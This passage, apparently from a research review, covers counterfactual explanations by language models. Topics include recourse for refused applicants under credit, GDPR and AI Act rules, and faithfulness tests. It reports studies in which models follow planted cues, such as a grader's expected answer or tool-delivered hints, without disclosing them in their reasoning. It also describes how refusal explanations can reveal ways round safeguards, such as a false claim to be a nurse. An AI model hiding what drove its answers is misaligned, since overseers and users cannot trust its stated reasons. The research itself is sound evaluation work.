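Much of the disagreement over scale arises because studies tested different ranges of model sizes. The largest gains in the table come at or below 7 billion parameters, and the flip rate hardly changes between 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) also had models pick out key words first. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, they report flip rates of 65, 67 and 64 per cent on an inference task for Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Size can still matter above 7 billion, however, as Llama's flip rate on inference under the direct prompt rose from 65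 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 87 per cent at 70 billion.

In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' main results, larger models tended to produce more valid counterfactuals than smaller models of the same family, doing better in 12 of 18 comparisons and tying in one. This contradicts their statement that smaller models tend to produce more valid counterfactuals.

The studies also measure different things. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how close an edit is to the original text, but they don't know what the smallest sufficient edit would be. Their flip rates are most comparable to Mayne and colleagues' default results, in which models also changed their answers more than 90 per cent of the time. Changing "dull" to "engaging" moves a review far past the decision boundary, so a model can succeed without locating that boundary. Finding the floor area at which the model's valuation of a house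 changes is a different task, and there is no good evidence that larger models are better at it. Running the house task on one family of models, from the smallest to the largest, would help settle this.

The rise with model size may reflect better common sense about film reviews rather than better self-knowledge. In their direct prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues refer to "the classifier" and don't tell the model that it produced the label itself. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether a model's own edits flip its labels more often than another model's edits do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for explanations in ordinary prose, which a later section covers.

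### Tests on models from 2026

No published test appears to have measured excess distance on a frontier model released in 2026. Even the September 2026 study by Kalyvas and colleagues used models from 2024. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) comes closest, with two smaller 2026 releases, GLM-4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, among its six models. Each model answered 150 medical exam questions, rewrote each case so that a different option would be correct, and answered the rewritten case. In one success, a model changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which raised the correct drug dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units.

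A rewrite passed only if the model chose the target option and the change was plausible and small. Of the 900 attempts, 25 per cent passed. The pass rate was 25 per cent for MiniMax and 11 per cent for GLM. The most common failure was that the model's answer stayed the same, which happened in 43 per cent of all attempts. These rates aren't directly comparable to those of Mayne and colleagues. The target was the first option that differed from the original answer, so a small change may not always have been possible. Language models, rather than doctors, judged plausibility.

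Newer models have also been tested on a simpler skill, judging whether a given piece of information affected their answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer, then asked whether they had relied on the suggestion. GPT-5.5 reported relying on it in 55 per cent of cases where it had changed the answer and in 23 per cent of cases where it had not. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of case was 66 per cent, the highest of the eleven models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

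A model needs more than general knowledge to judge what would have changed its answer, because models react differently to the same edit. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a maths problem implies that Alex weighs 498 pounds, and an added note gives the recorded weight as 497. The note changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10, but Claude Opus 4.7's in only 3.

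Training can improve this skill. Zhou and colleagues ran each question four more times without the suggestion to see whether it had mattered, then trained four open models to report the result. The models' average accuracy on the two kinds of case rose from 49–80 per cent to 85–90 per cent. *Would this change your answer?* similarly trained models on the measured effects of edits to their prompts, and they became substantially better at predicting such effects. A model with this skill could check its own candidate counterfactuals before offering one. That step failed when DeepSeek's model followed the six-step plan.

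## Whether the advice reverses a refusal

An explanation of a refusal is most useful if acting on it leads to an approval. Language models now write some of these explanations, even when a fixed set of rules made the decision. US and EU law requires organisations to explain certain refusals, but it doesn't require that following the explanation lead to an approval.

### What the law requires

Under Regulation B of the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant missed the qualifying score is not enough. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, says lenders must disclose the principal reasons, including any factor that triggers an automatic refusal. It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders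 don't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying it was too short.

Lenders may choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. This method doesn't check whether improving those factors would have led to an approval. In 2023 the CFPB also told lenders that use AI not to pick inaccurate reasons from its sample checklist. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). Under the official interpretation, the reasons must still accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

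The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a woman couldn't get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment had rated her creditworthiness as too low. The assessment company told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it gave her suggested that she was creditworthy.

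The Court ruled that she had a right to an understandable explanation of how the company had actually used her data, and that a formula or a description of every step would not be enough. For credit profiling, a national court may accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. But the Court said the right is mainly meant to let people contest the decision, and a person can do that without learning how to qualify next time.

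Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including many in hiring, credit and public benefits. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where no other EU law grants this right.

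Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026 under Article 113, which does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, after an amendment delayed them, so it is unclear whether applicants can already rely on Article 86.

### A true reason that does not help

US public housing rules bar families that have net assets above $100,000 or own a home suitable to live in. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a test case in which both restrictions apply. Given the rules and the application, the small model Gemma 4 12B explained that the family's assets were over the limit. This is true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family reduces its assets below $100,000 and reapplies, it will be refused again because it still owns the home.

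Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal without changing the request. The request stays fixed because a student who wants a particular grant gains nothing from learning that a different application would have succeeded. Gemma's explanation is not recourse-valid, but one that cited both the assets and the home would be.

A reason here is a smallest set of facts that, together with the request, guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are. The housing case has two reasons, each consisting of one fact. The rules alone determine whether a single reason is enough. The following proof assumes that the request can succeed under some set of facts.

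Suppose an explanation cites reason A, and another reason B has no facts in common with it. If the applicant changes only facts in A, B is unchanged and still guarantees a refusal. Changing facts in A can therefore reverse the refusal only if A shares a fact with every other reason.

If A does share a fact with every other reason, at least one change to A's facts will reverse the refusal. Otherwise, the request and the facts outside A would together guarantee the refusal, and some smallest set of those outside facts would be a reason that shares nothing with A. If the applicant can't change certain facts, such as citizenship, those stay fixed along with the request, and the shared fact must be one the applicant can change.

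For example, suppose a lender refuses anyone with high debt who rents their home, and anyone with high debt who has been in their job for less than a year. If both rules apply to an applicant, an explanation that cites either one is recourse-valid, because neither rule would apply if they paid off the debt. But an applicant told that the problem is high debt and renting might buy a home and still be refused under the second rule. A recourse-valid explanation includes the facts that need to change, but it may not specify which ones those are or how to change them.

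Like the simplest methods for credit scoring, the definition also leaves out how changing one fact can change another. If a family sells its home to qualify for public housing, the proceeds may push its assets back over the limit.

### How often the explanations fail

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of published rules into programs. Three decide eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and federal student aid, and four control access to computer systems. Each program uses at most ten facts, so a computer can check every combination. In six of the systems, 95 to 100 per cent of the refusals with two or more reasons could not be reversed using just one cited reason. In the seventh, which controls access to a code repository, the reasons share a fact about the user's role, so citing any one of them is enough.

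The test cases were 420 refusals, half with several reasons and half with one. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of these refusals. The larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. The standard prompt contained the request, the decision, the rules and an instruction to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model then listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and a program checked whether any change to those facts would reverse the refusal.

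Evaluations of explanations usually check whether the stated reasons are correct. To find out whether correctness predicts recourse, Arunkumar V used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen recourse-valid explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. If two valid explanations score 5 and 3 and two invalid ones score 4 and 2, the valid one scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

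Checking whether the explanation named a true reason predicted recourse with an AUROC of 0.93 among the small open models when the refusal had one reason, but only 0.49 when it had several. Two other measures of correctness did no better across all 20 models. Of the explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37 per cent cited facts that the applicant could not change in any way that reversed the refusal.

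Language models acting as judges also missed most of these failures when asked whether the reasons were correct. Three judges, who saw the rules and the case, rated 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. Two of them did much better when asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the cited facts. GPT-6 Luna's AUROC rose to 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B's to 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B's reached only 0.67. An organisation therefore needs some cases with known answers to check whether its judge is good enough.

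The frontier models gave recourse-valid explanations for 92 to 99 per cent of the refusals that had several reasons, while open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters did so for 23 to 70 per cent. All groups did worse as the number of reasons grew. The table shows the average share of recourse-valid explanations on the 186 cases that had at least two reasons with the request held fixed.

| Reasons | Cases | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models | Facts in the smallest working change |
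|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 50 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 34 | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% | 4.5 |

In the last row, the smallest working change involves more than four facts on average. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unhelpful, but a notice that stopped at four could leave out something the applicant has to fix. These are not credit rules, though, and some reasons contain more than one fact.

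Citing every fact in the file would let a model pass the test, since adding facts never makes a recourse-valid explanation invalid, but this doesn't explain the frontier models' results. Claude Opus 5.5 cited 4.9 facts on average and gave recourse in 99 per cent of cases. The same number of facts chosen at random would have given it in 45 per cent.

When four open models could reason before answering, their rates rose from 40–77 per cent to 89–99 per cent. Reasoning had not helped models to find minimal changes that would alter their own predictions about house prices, income or heart disease. It may help here because the prompt contains the rules, so a model can work out the consequences of a change without predicting its own behaviour. When Gemma 4 31B had to explain refusals without seeing the rules, its rate fell from 97 to 58 per cent overall, and from 100 to 15 per cent on public housing.

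### What improves the advice

The simplest improvement is to ask the model to name every rule or missing permission that caused the refusal. This helped all 14 open models that had started below 90 per cent, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The explanations became longer, and most of the small models also cited more irrelevant facts. Asking the models to address the applicant and write as much as they needed helped nine of the 11 small models, and follow-up tests on three of them suggest that most of the improvement came from the extra length.

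Arunkumar V tested three small models and found that asking them what would have to change, the counterfactual question, had almost no effect. The share of their advice that would reverse a refusal (the recourse-valid share) changed by between −6 and +2 percentage points. That share averaged 95 per cent when the prompt listed every reason for the refusal, computed from the rules. An organisation that already runs its rules as a program can compute these reasons, so the model only has to put them into plain language.

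The advice worked less often when Arunkumar V applied exactly the changes that an explanation proposed. When asked what had to change, the three small models proposed a specific change in 81 to 86 per cent of their explanations, but one that reversed the refusal in only 17 to 21 per cent. Across 13 models writing directly to applicants, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the advice worked as written in 8 to 56 per cent of explanations, although 37 to 95 per cent were recourse-valid. Nobody checked by hand whether the program had read the proposed changes correctly, so these figures are less certain than the recourse-valid rates, which the author checked by labelling the cited facts in 200 explanations. The resulting verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 95 per cent of the time.

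The study drew its cases evenly from all possible combinations of facts, so the results don't show how often real applicants face several reasons for refusal at once. The rules are also simplified, and those for food assistance cover only people who live alone. No human applicants read the explanations, but six language models stood in for them in a side test. When an explanation named only one reason, the models chose changes that dealt with every reason in 1 to 4 per cent of trials. Real applicants might do better if they asked a caseworker, or worse if they misread the notice.

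Sometimes nothing an applicant can change would reverse a refusal, and the most useful advice is to tell them so. In the three benefit systems, applicants could not reverse 45 to 86 per cent of the possible refusals with several reasons, because facts such as immigration status or a permanent ban rule out an approval. Arunkumar V did not test whether models tell applicants this. A model's list of every reason for such a refusal may be entirely accurate and still lead the applicant to fix things that won't get them approved.

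### When the model makes the decision

In these tests, a program makes the decision and the model only explains it, so anyone with the program can check the advice by running it. If a language model reads the application and makes the decision, there are no written rules for computing the reasons. The proof also assumes that some facts guarantee a refusal, but a language model may refuse the same application on some runs and approve it on others.

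An applicant who pays off a debt and then gets an approval can't tell whether the repayment made the difference. A more useful definition of recourse would require the change to raise the approval rate to some agreed level, such as 95 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, it takes at least 59 runs on the changed file, all ending in approval, to show that the rate exceeds 95 per cent.

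Another problem is that harmless paraphrases can flip a model's answers. An applicant might turn a refusal into an approval by rewriting a personal statement, without any change in income, debts or experience. This counts as recourse in the narrow sense, because the applicant can do it and it reverses the decision, but it gives the lender no more reason to expect repayment.

Avasarala and colleagues separate improvement, which makes a person more likely to repay, from gaming, which raises only the score. Opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score is their example of gaming. In their model of a linear scoring system, each action has a cost that grows with the square of its size. If the features don't affect each other, the recommended amount of an action is

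a = κw / 2c

Here w is the weight of the feature in the score, c sets how hard it is to change, and κ sets how strongly people respond. The formula doesn't account for whether the action makes anyone a better borrower. Suppose κ is 2 and both debt reduction and extra cards have a weight of 1, but c is 2 for debt reduction and 0.5 for extra cards. The formula then gives 0.5 units of debt reduction and 2 units of extra cards. The score rises by 2.5, but if the cards have no effect on repayment, only 0.5 of that reflects a real improvement.

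When many applicants follow such advice, the scores overstate how well people will repay. When the lender retrains the model to correct this, the old advice may stop working. Avasarala and colleagues look for a stable model, which stays the same when the lender retrains it on the people who followed its advice. On a partly synthetic loan dataset and a dataset of credit card customers in Taiwan, stable models made smaller errors than models trained without considering how people would respond. The advantage grew as people responded more strongly.

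The method requires a causal graph of how each action affects the other features and repayment, and nobody has one for the wording of a personal statement. Rewording also takes almost no effort, so c is close to zero and the formula would recommend extensive rewording. Some rewriting is legitimate, however. Adding a job that the first version left out gives the lender better information, even though it doesn't make the applicant a better borrower.

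Advice can also fail when the model hasn't changed. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a case where only the two highest-scoring candidates in each round succeed. The two who lose in the first round learn that they needed a score of 0.51, and both reach it. In the next round a new candidate scores higher, so only one of them gets in. The same could happen in hiring if a language model ranks applicants for a few interviews. Ceccon and colleagues train a system to set targets that should remain good enough for a fixed number of rounds, and they test it in simulations with tabular features.

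A language model's decisions can change when the organisation using it switches to a new version, rewrites the instructions or replaces the examples in the prompt. Advice for tabular classifiers can guard against such changes with a safety margin that takes the applicant well past the decision boundary, but it is hard to say what a larger margin would be in free text. A lender could instead keep the old model and prompt for applicants who come back within a stated period, or promise to honour its advice during that time.

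Most of the evidence on language models in public benefits concerns their use in assisting agency staff. Arunkumar V cites a 2025 report by Kennan and colleagues on agencies using language models to turn food assistance and Medicaid policy into code. The code was accurate but incomplete. If it leaves out a rule, so will any list of reasons computed from it, and an applicant could fix everything on the list and still not qualify. Arunkumar V also cites Gosciak and colleagues (2026), who found that caseworkers follow a chatbot's answers about food assistance, so a chatbot's incomplete explanation could reach applicants through a caseworker they trust.

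The lending and hiring experiments in earlier sections measured how models react to edited loan scenarios and job applications. They did not follow applicants who acted on an explanation and applied again, so they can't show how often such advice reverses a refusal.

### Recourse for an ordinary response

Most people who use a language model are not applying for anything, and if a chatbot refuses a question or answers it badly, they can rewrite the prompt and see the result within seconds. An explanation of what to change is more useful when each attempt is slow or expensive, as when an agent takes an hour to finish a task.

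Explaining a refusal can also help people get around a safeguard. Suppose a model declines to discuss dangerous drug doses but answers if the user claims to be a nurse. A real nurse who adds this gives the model relevant information, but anyone can type the same sentence, and the model usually can't check it. So if a developer makes its model list every change that would reverse a refusal, the developer is also publishing instructions for misuse. Arunkumar V sees the same risk in access control, where a full list of reasons can help an attacker probe the rules, but argues that benefit applicants should learn every reason, or at least that more than one applies.

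Sometimes only the developer can make the change that would reverse a refusal. A shop's chatbot may refuse to discuss refunds because of a line in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. Customers usually can't see or edit that line, so a counterfactual about it gives them no recourse, although the developer can use it to fix the problem. The edit affects every later conversation, so the developer has to check both that it reverses this refusal and that the chatbot still refuses the requests it should.

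The person affected may also be someone who never used the model. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to summarise a candidate's public record and the summary is unfair, a better prompt would help, but the candidate doesn't write the prompt and may never see the summary. If the recruiter discloses a counterfactual explanation, it could still give the candidate grounds to challenge the decision.

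## Testing whether stated reasons match measured causes

When a language model refuses a loan, its explanation may cite the applicant's high debt even though the postcode made the difference. If no written rules exist to check the explanation against, a lender can change the debt or the postcode and run the model again. The edit is used here to measure what influenced the answer, not to explain it. The model's explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives match those influences.

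### Inserting a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simplest test of this kind. In one example, a model had to judge whether a description of a musician in a black suit implies or contradicts the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It answered that the description does neither, explaining that not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model changed its answer to contradiction and explained that "A man is not a tall person." The new explanation doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer, so it fails the test.

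Let Iᵢ be 1 if insertion i changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let Eᵢ be 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word. The pass rate is

Σ EᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ

Atanasova and colleagues tested versions of T5, a small language model, that they had trained on human-written explanations. When an inserted word changed the answer, the explanation omitted that word 41 to 60 per cent of the time on pairs of sentences and 67 to 88 per cent on two common-sense tasks. These figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general, because they cover only the insertions that the search found.

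An explanation that repeats the whole input always passes because it contains every inserted word. This matters when researchers use the test to improve explanations. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, had four models revise their explanations three times, which lowered the average failure rate from 55 to 36 per cent. In the best version, the prompt for each revision listed the five input words that most influenced the answer, according to weights inside the model.

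The explanations also grew longer with each revision. Length can't explain the whole improvement, because revisions based on the model's own written criticism were even longer but lowered the failure rate only to 48 per cent. But Wang and Atanasova didn't measure how often the revised explanations named words that had no effect, so part of the gain may come from naming more of the input.

### Correlating effects with mentions

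Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore tested whether explanations mention influential words more often than other words. They also replaced the yes-or-no measure of influence with the total shift in the model's probabilities:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P and Q are the probabilities of each answer before and after the insertion. Like the divergence used with paraphrase baselines, this registers changes that a flip rate misses. It also gives little weight to answers that flip too easily. If a question has two possible answers, moving one of them from 49 to 51 per cent changes the model's choice but gives a shift of only 0.02. The score is the correlation between the shifts and the mentions:

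r = Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)(Eᵢ − Ē) / √[Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)² · Σ (Eᵢ − Ē)²]

Here Iᵢ is the size of the shift, and Ī and Ē are averages over all the insertions. Suppose five inserted words cause shifts of 0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the model's explanations mention only the first two. The average shift is 0.24 and the average mention value is 0.4. The numerator is 0.52 and the denominator is 0.544, so the correlation is about 0.96. If the explanations also mention the third and fourth words, it falls to 0.43. If they mention all five, every Eᵢ equals the average and the correlation is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero, so repeating the input no longer earns a good score.

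The two tests can rank explanations differently. The table shows results for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters when it answered before explaining.

| Task | Failures on the word-insertion test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 29% | 0.41 |
| Common-sense questions | 24% | 0.08 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense | 70% | 0.17 |

The model failed least often on the common-sense questions, but its explanations for those questions repeated much of the input, so readers could tell almost nothing about whether a word mattered from whether an explanation mentioned it.

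A follow-up paper, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), found that the correlation has its own weakness, which is that it favours concise explanations when few insertions change the answer. Suppose a model mentions 80 per cent of the inserted words that change its answer and 20 per cent of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the answer, the correlation between changes and mentions is 0.6. If only one insertion changes the answer for every hundred that don't, the same behaviour gives a correlation of 0.15, because the unnecessary mentions far outnumber the useful ones. Insertions are usually this ineffective. On the task about sentences that defy common sense, only 1.4 per cent of them changed the answer of a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

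To compute their replacement score, they ask each model for explanations of five different lengths. They plot one point per length, showing the share of influential words that the explanations mention against the share of other words that they mention, and measure the area under the curve. If the only point is at 80 per cent of influential words and 20 per cent of other words, the area is 0.8, however rare influential words are. A model that mentions every word or none gets 0.5, the lowest possible score.

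Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with up to 72 billion parameters, and scored the instruction-tuned ones on this measure. Within each family, larger models scored higher, and scores rose with accuracy on the tasks. The researchers caution that on common-sense tasks, the true reason for a correct answer is usually one people would accept. The trend may not hold when a model has used information it was told to ignore.

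Some failures are also open to interpretation. In one case, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had to decide whether a man sweeping the ground near a building was outdoors. At first it was almost certain that the text didn't settle the question, but when the building was described as "greyish", it became 94 per cent confident that he was outdoors. Its explanation cited the sweeping but not the colour. A paraphrase baseline could show whether the colour mattered or the model was just sensitive to rewording.

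### From words to concepts

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures the influence of whole concepts, such as age or experience, because people asking about a hiring decision want to know about these rather than single adjectives. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 runs, it preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations often cited age and personal qualities but never gender.

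The method has another language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The causal effect of concept C in question x is the average change in the distribution of answers:

CE(x, C) = average over edits of Σ P′(y) · log[P′(y)/P(y)]

P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is its probability after the edit. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the edit doesn't change the probabilities. In the nursing example, the older candidate's chance of being chosen rises from 0.26 to 0.70 and the younger one's falls from 0.74 to 0.30. With natural logarithms, the effect of the swap is 0.70 · log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.

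The explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C), is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and edited questions. It is zero for gender in this example. The faithfulness of the explanations for a question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts. It is high if the model often cites the concepts that affect its answers and rarely cites the others.

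A question may contain only three concepts, and 50 responses to each version give only rough estimates of the effects. Matton and colleagues therefore pool information across questions with a Bayesian hierarchical model. They assume that concepts in the same category, such as gender and wealth, tend to have effects of similar size within a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. The model pulls uncertain estimates towards the typical size for their category. A second hierarchical model pulls each question's correlation towards the dataset average. Pooling makes the estimates more stable, but it can understate an effect that is large in only one question.

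The researchers tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 medical exam questions. The table shows the average correlation for each, with 90 per cent intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

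The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but the individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the question is who is incompetent. All three models nearly always declined to choose. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help.

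The mention of wealth had apparently made the models cautious about stereotypes, but their explanations cited only the ambiguity of the question. GPT-3.5's explanations also left out a bias: the model was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help if he was rich. It still scored 0.72 on this question, compared with −0.34 for GPT-4o, because the men's actions did influence its answers. Explanations can therefore score well even when they omit the influence that matters most to the people affected.

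One medical question described a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, 0.32, but its explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A hospital that checked only the stated reasons would miss the factor with the largest measured effect. Effects as small as 0.07 may reflect rewording alone. Matton and colleagues also say that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, because it changes them one at a time.

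### Planting a cue

Researchers can avoid having to separate one concept from the rest of a text by planting a cue, such as a suggested answer, that pushes the model towards a particular response. If the model switches to that response, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's examples so that the correct one always came first (described by Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, 2024). Models then chose the first option even when it was wrong, and gave other reasons for their choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) reports their results in *Lie to Me*: Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues in only 25 per cent of the cases where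 they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each cue pointed to a wrong answer, and a case counted only if the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. Mention rates averaged 70 per cent, but they varied by cue and by model, from 40 per cent for Seed 1.6 Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

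| Cue | Cases where the answer switched | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 54% |
| A data tag gives this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79% |

Models mentioned the most improper influences most often, though one might expect them to hide these. Mention rates were almost unrelated to the number of parameters a model uses per token. This doesn't contradict the trend Siegel and colleagues found, since they compared models within families and on different tasks.

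These rates apply to the chain of thought, which users may never see. In a rougher keyword check, Young found references to the cue in about 88 per cent of the chains of thought but only 29 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

### Cues that arrive through tools

Agents often learn about a user from emails, notes or search results instead of from the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the source of this information affects what models disclose. In one scenario, a model advises on a county board's vote about resettling refugees, and a cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the model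 has to infer the user's political leaning.

They set a stricter standard than a mention. The reasoning must say that the model is tailoring its answer to the preference. The share of all responses that follow the cue without saying so is

UAR = CFR · (1 − VCR)

CFR is the share of responses that side with the cue, and VCR is the share of those responses whose reasoning states the decision to tailor the answer. If CFR is 0.5 and VCR is 0.4, the share of all responses that side with the cue without disclosing it is 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3. Using both rates distinguishes a model that follows cues openly from one that rarely follows them.

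Gema and colleagues tested 15 open models, including 2026 releases such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Every model stated its decision most often when the user's message summarised the preference and least often when a tool returned raw material. In all 15 models, the share of undisclosed following was higher for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. A prompt telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed following rose for cues in the user's message.

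Across the four conditions, 43 to 58 per cent of responses agreed with the cue, but this doesn't show how often the cue had an effect. Each scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that always took a side and ignored the cue would agree with it half the time. The researchers kept only cases where the model took no side without the cue, which removes many coincidental matches but not all. The comparison between tools and messages is more reliable because both used the same cue text.

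### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a cue may be incomplete without misrepresenting anything, because any short account of a large computation has to omit something. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90 per cent for a small Gemma model with 16 samples but stayed below 50 per cent for two Llama models. For cues hidden in data tags or visual marks, more samples made little difference.

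A measure of this kind rises with k, the number of chains sampled, whenever the mention rate is above zero. If each chain has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the cue, at least one of 16 will mention it 89 per cent of the time. The result shows that the model can mention the cue, but a user normally reads one chain, which would omit it 87 per cent of the time. The user then doesn't learn what changed the answer, whether the omission counts as unfaithful or incomplete.

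Deciding whether an explanation mentions a factor is also difficult. Matching words can miss paraphrases. Atanasova and colleagues read 800 explanations from their models and found none that paraphrased the inserted word, but newer models write more freely. Matching words also counts explanations that name a factor only to dismiss it. Language models can judge the meaning instead, but their judgments depend on the instructions. Young's second method, which accepted matching phrases and sent only unclear cases to three judge models, gave an overall mention rate of 83 per cent instead of 70. For the professor cue, it gave 97 per cent instead of 54, which moved that cue from second lowest to highest. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) recommends reporting the range of results from several classifiers.

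Random variation causes false failures. If a model would have switched answers without the cue, the cue had no influence to report, but the test still counts a missing mention as a failure. Young's data allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. A sixth cue only moved the suggested answer to the first position, and models switched to that answer in 186 of about 6,000 runs. If the new position had no effect, those switches happened by chance, and about as many would be expected for each of the other cues. That would be 29 per cent of the cases for the cue about an earlier conversation, but only 6 per cent for the one about unauthorised access. If none of these chance switches came with a mention of the cue, removing them raises the first cue's mention rate from 36 to 50 per cent and the second's from 79 to 84 per cent, which leaves a smaller but still large gap between them.

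The same problem would grow if capable models stopped following cues, because chance switches would make up a larger share of the remaining cases. So far, these models still follow cues. The text cues in Young's study changed many answers, and the irrelevant note about a person's weight, described earlier, usually changed GPT-5.5's answer.

Edits to a single factor can also make a faithful explanation look wrong. If either of two reasons is enough to cause a refusal, removing just one leaves the refusal unchanged. Both measured effects are then zero, and an explanation that correctly cites both reasons scores badly. Testing every combination of factors would reveal this, but five factors have 32 combinations and 20 have more than a million.

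In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) conclude from problems like these that existing tests are unsuited to the explanations language models give for their own answers. They argue that the tests do not account for random outputs or for sensitivity to trivial changes, such as a missing comma. The tests also assume that each part of the input contributes independently, but a model may rely on what it learned in training and give the same answer after the relevant words are removed.

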